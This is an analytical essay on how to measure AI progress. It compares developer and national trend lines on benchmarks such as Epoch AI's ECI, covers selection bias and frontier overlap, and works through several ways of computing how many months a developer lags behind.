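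The lines in this table still do not cover quite the same period. Z.ai's first model in the data is from 30 September 2025, so its line misses the slower months that the American lines include. When all the lines start in late September 2025, OpenAI gains 19.9 points per year, Anthropic 18.9, Z.ai 16.4 and Moonshot 15.9. Z.ai drops from first of these four to third, although its own data are unchanged. The shorter lines are less certain, so the new order is no more reliable than the old one. A claim that one developer is improving faster should hold for several reasonable starting dates.

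### Picking the fastest developers after seeing the data

The four developers whose ECI slopes appear in the July study are also the four fastest of the seven in the September data. An analyst who picks out the fastest of many developers will, on average, overstate their pace, because the steepest fitted slopes are more likely to be inflated by chance errors, such as a first score that is too low or a last score that is too high.

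Suppose seven developers all improve by exactly 14 points a year, and each fitted slope has a standard error of 2.5. The steepest fitted slope will average about 17.4 and the flattest about 10.6. A reader who saw only these two would conclude that one company was improving more than 60% faster than the other.

scaling01 recognised the problem. In a list of possible reasons for the Chinese developers' high rates on the Intelligence Index, the study mentions selection bias, because it was looking at the two fastest-growing Chinese developers, "whose risky bets have worked out", and perhaps a lucky period with few models. If all four Chinese developers had the same true pace and a standard error of 2.5, the two fastest-looking ones would still seem 1.7 points a year faster than they were. The comparison with America would be biased by that amount unless the analyst chose the American companies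 in the same way.

Choosing the comparison period after seeing the data has the same effect. Alibaba is one of the slower developers in the table, at 11.8 points per year. But in the comparison that starts in late September 2025, it is the fastest of the seven, at 20.9, because its line is then fitted to four models released between February and August 2026, after a long interval without a record.

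Four developers form six pairs, so the chance that at least one pair passes the test by luck is well above 5%. One protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of pairs. In the five-release example, this raises the margin from 8.8 points to about 14, which is larger than any difference in the July study. A less conservative correction that pools the scatter of all four developers would let Anthropic's two largest leads pass narrowly, but only if Mythos Preview is included.

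We can also test all the developers at once by comparing a fit with seven separate slopes to a fit with one shared slope. The separate slopes fit the September data better. If the true slopes were equal and the errors independent, differences this large would arise by chance less than 3% of the time, so the developers probably improve at different rates. But after correction for the 21 possible pairs, no single pair differs clearly. Anthropic and Google come closest to a clear difference, with slopes 5.7 points per year apart.

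The best check on a developer picked for its fast trend in July is to fit its later releases separately, because luck in the old scores does not carry over to new models. The same check is useful for developers that were left out. DeepSeek's best score was 149.2 when the July study appeared, and two new models raised it to 155.2 within a month. A study that had dropped DeepSeek as slow would have missed one of the summer's larger gains.

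### A leading developer compared with itself

Many analyses compare a developer with the frontier instead of a single rival. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models, which rises by 14 points a year, is a natural benchmark. But OpenAI made ten of the 13 models on that line, so comparing OpenAI with it mostly compares the company with itself.

A rough formula shows how much of a real difference this hides. If a developer supplies a share w of the frontier models, the frontier's slope is approximately

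w × (own slope) + (1 − w) × (slope of the others)

and the developer's apparent lead is only (1 − w) times its true lead. For OpenAI, 1 − w is 3/13, or 23%. Suppose OpenAI gained 20 points a year and everyone else 12. The frontier would rise by about 18.2, and OpenAI would seem to be 1.8 points a year faster than the leading group, when its true lead was 8. The exact figure depends on when each model came out. The test for a difference in slopes also fails here, because the same models, with the same errors, are in both lines.

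The solution is to remove the developer's models from the full data, recompute the frontier, and refit the trend line. Deleting them only from the existing frontier is not enough. Without OpenAI's ten models, only three would be left, and they would poorly represent what other companies could do, because OpenAI's higher scores had kept many of those companies' good models off the frontier.

In the September data, the rebuilt frontier has 11 reasoning models. It starts with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, the first such model in the data from another developer, and includes models such as Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.6 that had not led the original one. The slopes are:

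| Line | ECI points per year |
|---|---|
| Frontier with OpenAI | 14.2 |
| OpenAI alone | 14.1 |
| Frontier without OpenAI | 13.9 |

After the correction, OpenAI's slope is slightly steeper than the frontier's instead of slightly shallower, but both differences are far smaller than the uncertainty in the slopes. The overlap did not hide a real lead in pace here, because OpenAI and its competitors had improved at almost the same rate.

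The overlap did hide a lead in level, because a developer can never be ahead of a frontier that includes its own models. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026 with a score of 161.7, the best model from any other company was Claude Opus 4.7, with 155.9. OpenAI was 5.8 points ahead of its rivals, but its distance from the frontier was zero.

Moonshot has no model among the 13, so the original line can serve as its benchmark. Anthropic has one, Fable 5, and removing it lowers the frontier's slope from 14.2 to 14.0. The effect is small but larger than it would be for a typical model, because Fable 5 is at the end of the line.

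### Mozilla's doubling times for open and closed models

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares how fast open-weight and closed models are improving on METR's time horizons. In its September edition, the time horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5 months. For comparison, that is 3.1 doublings a year against 2.2. If both trends continued for a year, open models' horizons would grow about eightfold and closed models' four- to fivefold.

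The same fit puts open models 4.4 months behind. This is close to the four-month average that Epoch AI found on the ECI, but the two analyses do not agree on the slopes. Mozilla also expresses the lag as a ratio of 1.74 between the two groups' task lengths. This ratio follows from the lag and the doubling time, because horizons that double every 5.5 months grow by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, in 4.4 months.

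The sample behind the open slope is small and old. The update log on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, some Qwen models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, with the most recent entry from November 2025. It has no entry for Kimi K2.5, K2.6 or K3, for DeepSeek V4, or for any GLM model, though METR kept adding closed models until May 2026. METR warns against treating its results as a complete record of the most capable models.

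Mozilla states that closed models handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours and that open ones "get there" about four months later. When METR added its last open model, no model, open or closed, had a measured horizon that long. Claude Opus 4.5, released that same month, had a horizon of 5.3 hours. The statement about open models therefore extrapolates their trend line, though Mozilla does label its calculation a "simplified reproduction".

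Mozilla's slope for closed models is also lower than METR's. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the current set of tasks, gives a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, with an interval from 107 to 161 days. Mozilla's 5.5 months is about 167 days, just outside that interval and close to the 165 days METR obtained with its old tasks. At 131 days, closed models double 2.8 times a year, and the open models' slope exceeds theirs by 0.3 doublings a year instead of 0.9. For models released since 2024, METR found a doubling time of 89 days, which would mean closed models are improving faster than Mozilla's open ones.

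The change of task set could affect open and closed models differently. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 earlier models with the new tasks, and it left some out because they were far from the frontier when released, as most open models were. The new tasks lowered the horizon of one GPT-4 version by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so using the old task set for open models and the new one for closed models would mean comparing slopes on two different scales.

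Some doublings may also be easier than others. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that the 3.3 doublings from 3 to 30 minutes take comparatively little improvement. Closed models passed through this range earlier, so a line fitted to their recent releases covers fewer of these easy doublings than a line for open models that starts lower.

Errors in the human working times are a less likely cause of the difference. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in those times through to the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though some changed the horizons by much more. If Mozilla's two doubling times each shifted 10% towards the other, they would still be 4.3 months for open models and 5.0 for closed ones. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which could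 change the doubling time.

The ECI supports the opposite conclusion about pace. In Epoch AI's September data, 11 open-weight models, from DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to Kimi K3 in July 2026, each set a record for open models. A line through them rises by 10.4 points per year, while the closed frontier rose by 14.6 points per year over nearly the same period. The difference of 4.2 has a 95% margin of 2.8, so it passes the test for a difference in slopes. If the open line starts after R1, which was unusually strong for its time, the difference falls to 3.3, with a margin of 3.1.

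At Epoch AI's rough rate of 5 ECI points per doubling, these slopes correspond to a doubling every 5.8 months for open models and every 4.1 months for closed ones, nearly the reverse of Mozilla's figures. The ECI covers many skills besides the software tasks in METR's tests. But its line for open models includes six released after METR last measured an open model, including the strongest, K3, so it is the better guide to their pace in 2026.

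## How national frontier lines hide differences between developers

A national frontier is the maximum of the best scores of a country's developers. If fᵢ(t) is developer i's best score up to time t, a country with n developers has the frontier

F(t) = max(f₁(t), f₂(t), …, fₙ(t))

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) applies this rule to the United States and China. A model counts as a frontier model if it is more capable than every earlier model from the same country. CAISI then fits a least-squares line to each country's frontier models from OpenAI's o1 onwards.

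Analysts also have to decide which country a developer belongs to. Epoch AI listed Google DeepMind under both the United States and the United Kingdom in its December 2025 data, but only under the United States in its mid-2026 data. Under the older listing, the UK frontier was level with the US frontier at the end of 2025, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score in the world.

A maximum depends on only one developer at a time. The frontier's slope at any moment is therefore the current leader's slope, whatever the other companies are doing. Over a longer period the frontier also rises when a new leader appears above the old one:

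total rise = gains of each leader while it leads + jumps when the lead changes hands

### Three companies with the same slope

Suppose three companies each gain 10 points a year. Company A enters the market at 100, B enters a year later at 116, and C a year after that at 132.

| Year | A | B | C | National frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 116 | | 116 |
| 2 | 120 | 126 | 132 | 132 |

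The national frontier rises by 16 points a year, although no company in the country improves by more than 10. The other 6 points come from newcomers whose first models score higher than the previous leader's best. Adding more models barely changes the frontier's slope. If each company releases a model every quarter, a line through the 12 record-setting models of these three years rises by 15.4 points a year.

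The faster pace lasts only while stronger newcomers keep arriving. If nobody enters after C, the frontier's slope falls to 10. An analyst who extended the national line to year 5 would predict a score of 180, but C would score 162.

### Fast developers below the frontier

A national line can also miss fast progress. Suppose company D is at 140 and gains 10 points a year, while company E is at 120 and gains 20. For two years the national frontier rises by 10 points a year and does not reflect E's 40-point gain. E then catches up with D at 160 and begins to set the frontier, which now rises by 20 points a year.

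When two companies' straight trend lines cross, the steeper one is higher from then on, so a national frontier made of such lines can only bend upwards. The frontier can therefore steepen without either company changing its pace, which makes a steepening national line weak evidence that any company has sped up.

The Chinese frontier line hid most of Z.ai's progress between September 2025 and April 2026. In Epoch AI's mid-2026 data, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 scored 141.0 in September 2025, about four points below Alibaba's best model. GLM-4.7 (143.8) and GLM-5 (146.5) also fell short of the Chinese record, which GLM-5.1 broke on 7 April with 150.7. Z.ai had gained 9.7 points in just over six months, a pace of almost 19 points a year, but only the last 1.3 points raised the Chinese frontier.

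A country's frontier can never be lower than the best score of any of its companies, but a line fitted to national records can fall below a line fitted to one company's scores. In scaling01's projections, Moonshot's line reaches Claude Mythos Preview's score more than two months before China's line does. The two dates cannot both be right, because if Moonshot has reached that score, so has China. An analyst who has both kinds of line should either use the highest company line for the country or explain why that line is too steep. There is often good reason to think it is, because the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high.

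### The top score of many contenders

The same bias affects the scores themselves. Suppose five companies each have a model with a true level of 150, and each measured score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The national frontier includes only the highest measured score, which on average is about 153.5.

The size of the bias depends on the number of contenders:

| Equally capable companies | Average excess of the top score |
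|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.6 |

A country with five such companies would seem 1.8 points ahead of a country with two, even though all seven companies are equally good. At 14 points a year, that is a lead of about a month and a half. If the number of companies stays the same, the bias raises the national line without changing its slope. If the number grows from one to five over two years, the bias adds about 1.7 points a year to the slope.

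The bias nearly disappears when one company is far ahead, because luck then rarely decides who comes first. If one of the five companies were truly 10 points better than the rest, the top score would be too high by less than 0.1 points on average. DeLong's *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI* quotes an estimate that the best model's margin over the 90th-percentile model has fallen from 26% to 6%. Percentages of an ECI score mean little, since Epoch AI chose the scale's zero arbitrarily, but 6% of a score near 160 is about nine points. However, the bias depends on the lead over the closest rivals, which is often much smaller than the lead over the 90th-percentile model.

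Between 7 and 24 April 2026, four Chinese companies released models with similar scores in the mid-2026 data: GLM-5.1 (150.7), Kimi K2.6 (151.4), Qwen 3.6 Max (149.8) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (149.7). The 90% intervals are nine to ten points wide, which corresponds to a standard error of about 3 points per model. If those errors were independent, four equally capable models would typically spread over about 6 points. These spread over only 1.7, so much of the uncertainty is probably shared by all models, and a shared error doesn't affect which model comes first. If the independent part of the error is about 1 point per model, the Chinese frontier, which is set by the highest of the four scores, was too high by about 1 point.

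Real variation between models, unlike measurement error, lets a country improve its actual frontier by having more developers. If five companies train models of varying quality and one turns out unusually well, the country has that model. But the leading model's score still overstates what its developer usually achieves, so the developer's next model may be weaker than that score suggests.

### Who held the American and Chinese records

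The following table lists the national records since October 2025 in Epoch AI's mid-2026 data. When a company released two versions on the same day, it shows the better one.

| Country | Date | Model | Developer | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.5 |
| United States | 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.4 |
| United States | 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.7 |
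| United States | 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 |
| United States | 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.9 |
| United States | 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.3 |
| China | 6 November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 146.1 |
| China | 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 146.6 |
| China | 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 148.4 |
| China | 31 March 2026 | Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 149.4 |
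| China | 7 April 2026 | GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | 150.7 |
| China | 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 151.4 |
| China | 19 May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba | 153.2 |

The Chinese record changed hands six times in under seven months, and no company beat its own record, so all 7.1 points of the rise came from one company overtaking another. The slope of the Chinese line over these months therefore doesn't describe any particular company's progress. In the United States, OpenAI beat its own record three times, which accounts for 6.6 of the 10.8 points gained, so the slope of the American line mostly describes OpenAI.

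These changes of lead differ from those in the example with A, B and C because the four Chinese companies were not newcomers. Each had been improving below the record before it took the lead. Over a longer period, the Chinese line also includes companies that later stopped setting records. Baichuan and 01.AI held the record in 2023, but neither is among the record-setters above.

American leads used to last longer. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after March 2023, and the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

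### Records that change after the fact

Because Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, a company can gain or lose a past record without releasing anything.

| Period | Leader in one edition | Leader in another edition |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, United States | xAI's Grok 4, 147.4 (December 2025 data) | Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3 level at 147.1 (mid-2026 data) |
| End of 2025, United States | Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 154.0 (December 2025 data) | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.7 (mid-2026 data) |
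| End of 2025, China | Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, 145.3 (December 2025 data) | DeepSeek-V3.2, 146.6 (mid-2026 data) |
| Late February 2026, United States | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 156.6 (data on open and closed models) | OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, 155.9 (mid-2026 data) |
| June 2026, United States | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 161 (first published score) | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.3 (mid-2026 data) |

The February entry comes from the data Epoch AI published with its comparison of open and closed models. Part of the change at the end of 2025 occurs because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro share a single score in the older data but have separate scores in the newer data.

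In June, ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, putting Anthropic in the lead for the first time since Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. Fable 5 scored 161.0 in the mid-2026 data, which was 0.3 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, but it was ahead again in the September data. Claims that a company "took the lead" often depend on differences much smaller than the error in a single score.

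The top score is more stable than the identity of the record-holder. In all five cases, the two editions' top scores differ by 1.4 points or less. When two models are nearly equal, switching their order barely moves the national line but changes the list of record-holders. If such a list is used to judge companies, models within a point or two of each other are best treated as tied.

Epoch AI compares the national frontiers of the United States and China, counting scores within one point as equal. It finds the models that set a record for their country, dropping each country's earliest one because it was probably not at the true frontier. For each day, it then takes the best Chinese score and counts the time since the leading American model was last at or below that level. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first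 surpassed GPT-4.

The number of Chinese companies also affects this average. The gap grows by a day every day between Chinese records and can shrink only when a Chinese company sets a new one. If records arrive every six months, the average gap is three months longer than the gap on the day of a record, but if they arrive monthly, it is only half a month longer. A country's average gap can therefore shrink when more companies release models at different times, even if each company is as far behind as before.

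### CAISI's records and the depth of a country's field

CAISI's evaluations also show the lead among Chinese developers moving between companies. DeepSeek's models were the early reference points. In November 2025, CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at its release. DeepSeek V4 Pro took the lead in April 2026, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 took it in June. In preliminary cyber tests in July, UK AISI and CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, scoring 32% against 24% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. CAISI's American line starts with OpenAI's o1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest score in the results table CAISI published in May.

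CAISI and Epoch AI do not always name the same leader. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the best Chinese model CAISI had evaluated, but on Epoch's ECI it scored below Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, both released earlier that month. The two organizations also differ on the gap between V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5. Digital Today reported that V4 Pro scored about 200 points higher on CAISI's scale, which means roughly triple the odds of solving a task, but the two models are only 1.3 points apart on the ECI.

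The 200-point jump in three months compares DeepSeek's new model with an older one from Moonshot, so it does not measure any company's pace. DeepSeek released V4 Pro nearly five months after V3.2, and all its progress over that time appeared on one day. The 95% band around CAISI's trend lines contains the straight lines that fit the national records reasonably well. It does not account for this problem, because the fit treats those records as scatter around a single line rather than as points from several companies with their own lines.

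CAISI described Kimi K2 Thinking as only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, but considered the release important as a sign of "growing depth" in China's AI sector, with more companies reaching the domestic frontier and the global open-weight frontier. A national frontier line cannot show this depth, because it looks the same whether the leader has five close rivals or none.

One way to measure depth is to remove the leading company and see how far the frontier falls. In the mid-2026 data:

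| Date | Country | Leader removed | Best score with it | Best score without it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2026 | United States | OpenAI | 161.3 | 156.3 | 5.0 |
| 24 April 2026 | China | Moonshot | 151.4 | 150.7 | 0.7 |
| 16 June 2026 | United States | OpenAI | 161.3 | 161.0 | 0.3 |
| 16 June 2026 | China | Alibaba | 153.2 | 152.7 | 0.5 |

In April, the US frontier was well ahead of China's but depended heavily on OpenAI, while China's depended much less on its leading developer. By June, Fable 5 had removed most of the US frontier's dependence on OpenAI. Kimi K3 then made China's frontier more dependent on Moonshot. In the September data, Kimi K3 scored 3.7 points higher than the best model from any other Chinese company at the time.

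### Companies on the Arena leaderboard

The Arena leaderboard scores models using people's votes between two answers, on a points scale similar to chess ratings. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses it to compare countries and companies as of March 2026.

| Company | Country | Rating of best model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 1,503 |
| xAI | United States | 1,495 |
| Google | United States | 1,494 |
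| OpenAI | United States | 1,481 |
| ByteDance | China | 1,464 |
| Z.ai | China | 1,454 |
| Alibaba | China | 1,449 |
| DeepSeek | China | 1,424 |
| Mistral | France | 1,416 |
| Meta | United States | 1,335 |

Stanford HAI's chart of selected companies leaves out ByteDance and Z.ai, the two highest-rated Chinese companies in the table. Their ratings come from Stanford HAI's charts of countries and of open and closed models, where ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview is China's top-rated model and Z.ai's GLM-5 is the top-rated open-weight model. Readers who saw only the company chart would put the American lead over China at 54 points instead of 39.

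Stanford HAI expresses the 39-point lead as 2.7% and concludes that the performance gap between the two countries has "effectively closed". The percentage is a poor guide because subtracting 1,000 from every rating would triple it without changing any prediction. On a chess-type scale, a 39-point lead means voters should prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The leading models are close by this measure, but votes on answers are a narrow test. On the ECI, the American lead was 9.5 points for most of that month, or about eight months' progress at the frontier's recent pace.

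The differences within the United States were larger than the difference between the two countries. Anthropic was 168 points ahead of Meta, whose rating had been flat since early 2025. The American frontier line did not show Meta's stagnation because other American companies were setting the records.

It did not show Meta's recovery either. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 132.7 on the ECI, and a year later its Muse Spark scored 154.6. The two scores come from different editions, but the gain of about 22 points is far larger than any revision between them. Two models are too few for a trend line, but Meta had gone from far behind China's best model to about four points ahead of it. Neither country's frontier moved, because Muse Spark did not set an American record.

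Upward bias can also occur within one company on the Arena. Stanford HAI cites research arguing that selection effects arise when developers can test or swap several model variants outside the public record. If a company tries five equally good variants and publishes only the highest-rated one, its rating is too high for the same reason as the best score among five companies.

### Open-weight models reverse the order

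The United States leads overall, but China leads among models that anyone can download. On 3 December 2026, by Raschka's comparison on the Progress Index, the scores were:

| Group | Leading model | Score | Days behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, all countries | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 368 | 0 |
| Open-weight, China | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 337 | 93 |
| Open-weight, United States | Ergo (Amazon) | 323 | 177 |

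The best American open-weight model was therefore about three months behind the best Chinese one, when each model's lag is counted from the day a closed model first reached the same score. America's overall frontier is the higher of its closed and open-weight frontiers. Its closed models are much stronger, so even a large change in its open-weight models would not move the national line.

The American open-weight line also depended on a single model, Ergo, which Amazon had released only two days earlier. No other American open-weight model scored as high. An analyst who made the same comparison in November would have found a wider gap.

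The gap between Chinese and American open-weight models was already large on the ECI in June. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 152.7, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scored 140.6. Google's newer Gemma 4 had no score. In the overall comparison, though, the United States was eight points ahead of China.

Epoch AI notes that the gap between the two countries closely resembles the gap between closed and open-weight models, because nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights. But the two gaps can differ, since Qwen3.7-Max, which set the Chinese record in May, is available only through Alibaba's own services. Testing methods can also exclude closed models. For its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the Z.ai and DeepSeek models and ran them on its own servers, which it could not have done with Qwen3.7-Max. A series built entirely in this way would follow China's open-weight frontier,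 even if it were labeled "China".

### When a national line is the better choice

A national line has more data points than the line of any one company. From November 2025 to May 2026, China had seven record-setting models, and Moonshot had three. Lines through both sets have nearly the same slope, but very different margins:

| Line | Models | ECI points per year | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
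| China | 7 | 12.2 | ±3.7 |
| Moonshot | 3 | 11.8 | ±11.3 |

The margin of error for the national slope is somewhat too small because the analyst included only record-setting models. Leaving out the models that fell below the line makes Chinese releases look more regular than they are. Even so, half a year of data is enough to estimate a usable slope for China, but hardly enough for Moonshot.

National lines also depend less on one company's schedule. DeepSeek's best score in these data did not change between 1 December 2025 and 24 April 2026. An analyst who used DeepSeek to represent China would have seen no progress for nearly five months, although three other companies set four Chinese records in that time.

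For some questions, it doesn't matter which company made the model. In *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea argues that Moonshot's new Kimi model shows the success of Zhipu (Z.ai) was "not a one-off". If several companies can reach the same level, the country's progress is less likely to end when one of them runs into trouble. The state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) similarly attributes the narrowing to a wider group of developers who increasingly match DeepSeek's advances. A national line measures the combined result of competition among developers, including the effect of having more of them.

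A national frontier is the right measure of what a country could obtain from its own developers if it lost access to foreign models. It does not measure what people in the country can use today, because American companies can download Chinese open-weight models, and some of the strongest American models are available only to selected partners.

The choice of line therefore depends on the question:

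| Question | Line to use |
|---|---|
| Has Moonshot sped up? | Moonshot's developer line |
| Which company will set the next Chinese record? | The developer lines of all serious contenders, including those below the record |
| What is the best AI that China can build for itself? | China's national frontier, with closed models included |
| What could anyone in the world download and modify? | The open-weight frontier of all countries together |
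| How much would a country lose if its leading company failed or came under sanctions? | The national frontier with and without that company |
| Does a country's faster pace come from better companies or from more of them? | The national frontier next to the developer lines, with the number of contenders at each date |

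## Measuring how many months a developer is behind

The backward-looking lag is the time since the frontier first had the score that a trailing developer has now. On a chart it is the horizontal distance from the developer's latest score back to the frontier. If L(t) is the frontier's score at date t and F(t) the follower's, the lag ℓ is the solution of

L(t − ℓ) = F(t)

This lag needs only scores that already exist, whereas the forward-looking lag is a forecast. But the frontier rises in steps, so it often skips the exact score being matched. In Epoch AI's September data, Kimi K3 has 157.3 points, which the frontier skipped when it jumped from 156.2 (GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026) to 158.6 (GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March). Analysts therefore need a rule for when to count the frontier as having reached that score, and four rules are in use.

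### Four ways to compute the lag

The simplest rule measures the lag from the release of the first frontier model that matched or beat the follower's score. For K3, that model is GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out 133 days earlier, so the lag is 4.4 months. This rule gives the shortest defensible lag, because OpenAI may have been able to reach K3's score of 157.3 some time before it released GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 158.6.

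An analyst can bracket the lag by also measuring from the frontier model that scored just below the follower. GPT-5.3 Codex scored slightly below K3 and was released 161 days, or 5.3 months, earlier, so K3's lag is between 4.4 months (measured from GPT-5.4 Pro) and 5.3 months. Interpolation can give a single estimate. K3's score is 48% of the way from GPT-5.3 Codex's to GPT-5.4 Pro's, and the date 48% of the way between their releases is 4.9 months before K3's release.

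We can also measure the lag by finding the date when the frontier's fitted line reached the follower's score. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models was at 157.1 on 5 February and 157.4 a week later, so it passed the follower's score of 157.3 on about 10 February. That makes the lag 5.1 months.

The last method also fits a line to the follower's scores and measures the horizontal distance between the two lines. On K3's release date, the line through Moonshot's six models is at 154.7, well below K3's actual score. The frontier line passed 154.7 in early December 2025, so the distance is 7.4 months.

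| Measure | What it compares | Lag of K3 or Moonshot, in months |
|---|---|---|
| First match | K3 and the first frontier model at or above its score | 4.4 |
| Bracket | K3 and the frontier models just below and above it | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Conversion to a date | K3 and the frontier line | 5.1 |
| Distance between lines | Moonshot's line and the frontier line | 7.4 |

All four figures come from the same data. The first three describe one model, K3, and the fourth, the 7.4-month distance between the trend lines, describes how far behind Moonshot usually is. If K3 did unusually well by chance, the fourth figure is the better guide to how far behind Moonshot's next model will be, but it is out of date if Moonshot's progress has sped up.

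First match and the bracket depend only on the order of the scores, so stretching part of the scale can't change them. But they are sensitive to near-ties, because a tiny change in a score can move the follower past a frontier model and shift the lag by weeks. Conversion to a date changes smoothly with the score. At 14.2 points a year, each point corresponds to 0.85 months, so Epoch AI's 90% interval for K3, from 154.7 to 159.7, gives a lag of 3.1 to 7.3 months. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, since an error that affects K3 and the frontier models equally cancels out.

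### Kimi K3 on two scales

scaling01 reported both a bracket and a distance between lines for K3, using the Chinese and American frontier lines rather than Moonshot's own. The study did this on the ECI, with K3's preliminary score of 155.5, and on the Intelligence Index:

| Lag of K3, in months | ECI | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket | 4.4 to 5.3 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Interpolated within the bracket | 5.3 | 1.5 |
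| Distance between national lines | 6.1 | 2.9 |

On the ECI, K3 is between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, the same bracket as with the September data, although its score later rose by almost two points. The bracket stayed the same partly by luck, because K3 was only just above GPT-5.3 Codex. Its interpolated lag was 5.27 months, and the upper end of the bracket was 5.29. If K3 had scored slightly lower, it would have fallen between GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, and GPT-5.3 Codex, and the lag would have been 5.3 to 7.1 months.

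The distance between the lines is longer than the bracket, likely because GPT-5.3 Codex was a little weak for its date. In the September data, the frontier line reached that model's score on 12 January, 24 days before the model came out. Adding those 24 days to 5.3 months gives 6.1 months. K3 is probably not the cause, because its preliminary score was exactly on the Chinese trend line, according to thezvi.

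On the Intelligence Index, K3's neighbours are Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, released 49 and 37 days before it. The index's ceiling cannot explain why this bracket is so much shorter than the one on the other scale, because a ceiling squeezes scores together without changing their order, and the two scales order the models differently. K3 beat every model released before June on the Intelligence Index but was behind a model from March on the other scale.

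"K3 is about a month behind" and "K3 is about six months behind" are both correct readings of the same study, so a lag means little unless the scale and method are reported with it. A user who cares about everyday agentic work may reasonably prefer the shorter figure, while one who cares about general capability may reasonably prefer the longer one.

### How the lag changes

Suppose the frontier gains b points a year and the follower d. With straight lines, the lag is the gap in points divided by the frontier's slope:

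ℓ = (L(t) − F(t)) / b

The gap widens by b − d points a year. Dividing by b again gives the change in the lag:

dℓ/dt = (b − d) / b = 1 − d/b

Both times are in the same unit, so the result is in months per month. With b = 15 and d = 12, the lag grows by 1 − 12/15 = 0.2 months per month, or 2.4 months a year. A follower that starts six months (7.5 points) behind is 8.4 months (10.5 points) behind a year later.

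| Follower's slope, with the frontier at 15 | Change in lag per year |
|---|---|
| 0 | +12 months |
| 12 | +2.4 months |
| 15 | none |
| 18 | −2.4 months |

If two developers' trend lines have the same slope, the lag between them is constant, however large it is. A company can improve as fast as the leaders for years and still be the same number of months behind.

Moonshot is close to this case. Its slope of 13.7, compared with the frontier's 14.2, implies that its lag grows by 0.4 months a year. But the 95% interval for its slope runs from 7.2 to 20.2, so the lag could be growing by 5.9 months a year or shrinking by 5.1. The estimate for open-weight models as a group is less uncertain. Their slope of 10.4, compared with 14.6 for closed models, implies that they fall behind by another 3.5 months each year.

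The top row of the table applies to every developer between releases. While a company's best score stays the same, d is zero and its lag grows by one month every month. A new best score then cuts the lag at once by the gain in points divided by b, so a plot of the lag over time has a sawtooth shape. If the frontier rises 15 points a year, a company that releases a model every three months needs to gain 3.75 points each time to keep its lag from growing over time. If it gains only 3 points, its lag grows by 3 months between releases and falls by 2.4 months at each release.

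On the frontier line, Moonshot was 10.5 months behind the day before K3's release and 5.1 months behind on release day. Reports of a sudden catch-up often compare the lag just before a release with the lag just after it. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng, credits K3 with reducing the time gap between the best open and closed models from more than a year to about four months. Four months agrees with the first-match figure, but more than a year looks too high, at least on the ECI. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model before K3, was 8.6 months behind on the frontier line when it came out in June, and its lag had grown by only one month, to 9.6, by mid-July.

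When the frontier is not a straight line, the formula becomes

dℓ/dt = 1 − F′(t) / L′(t − ℓ)

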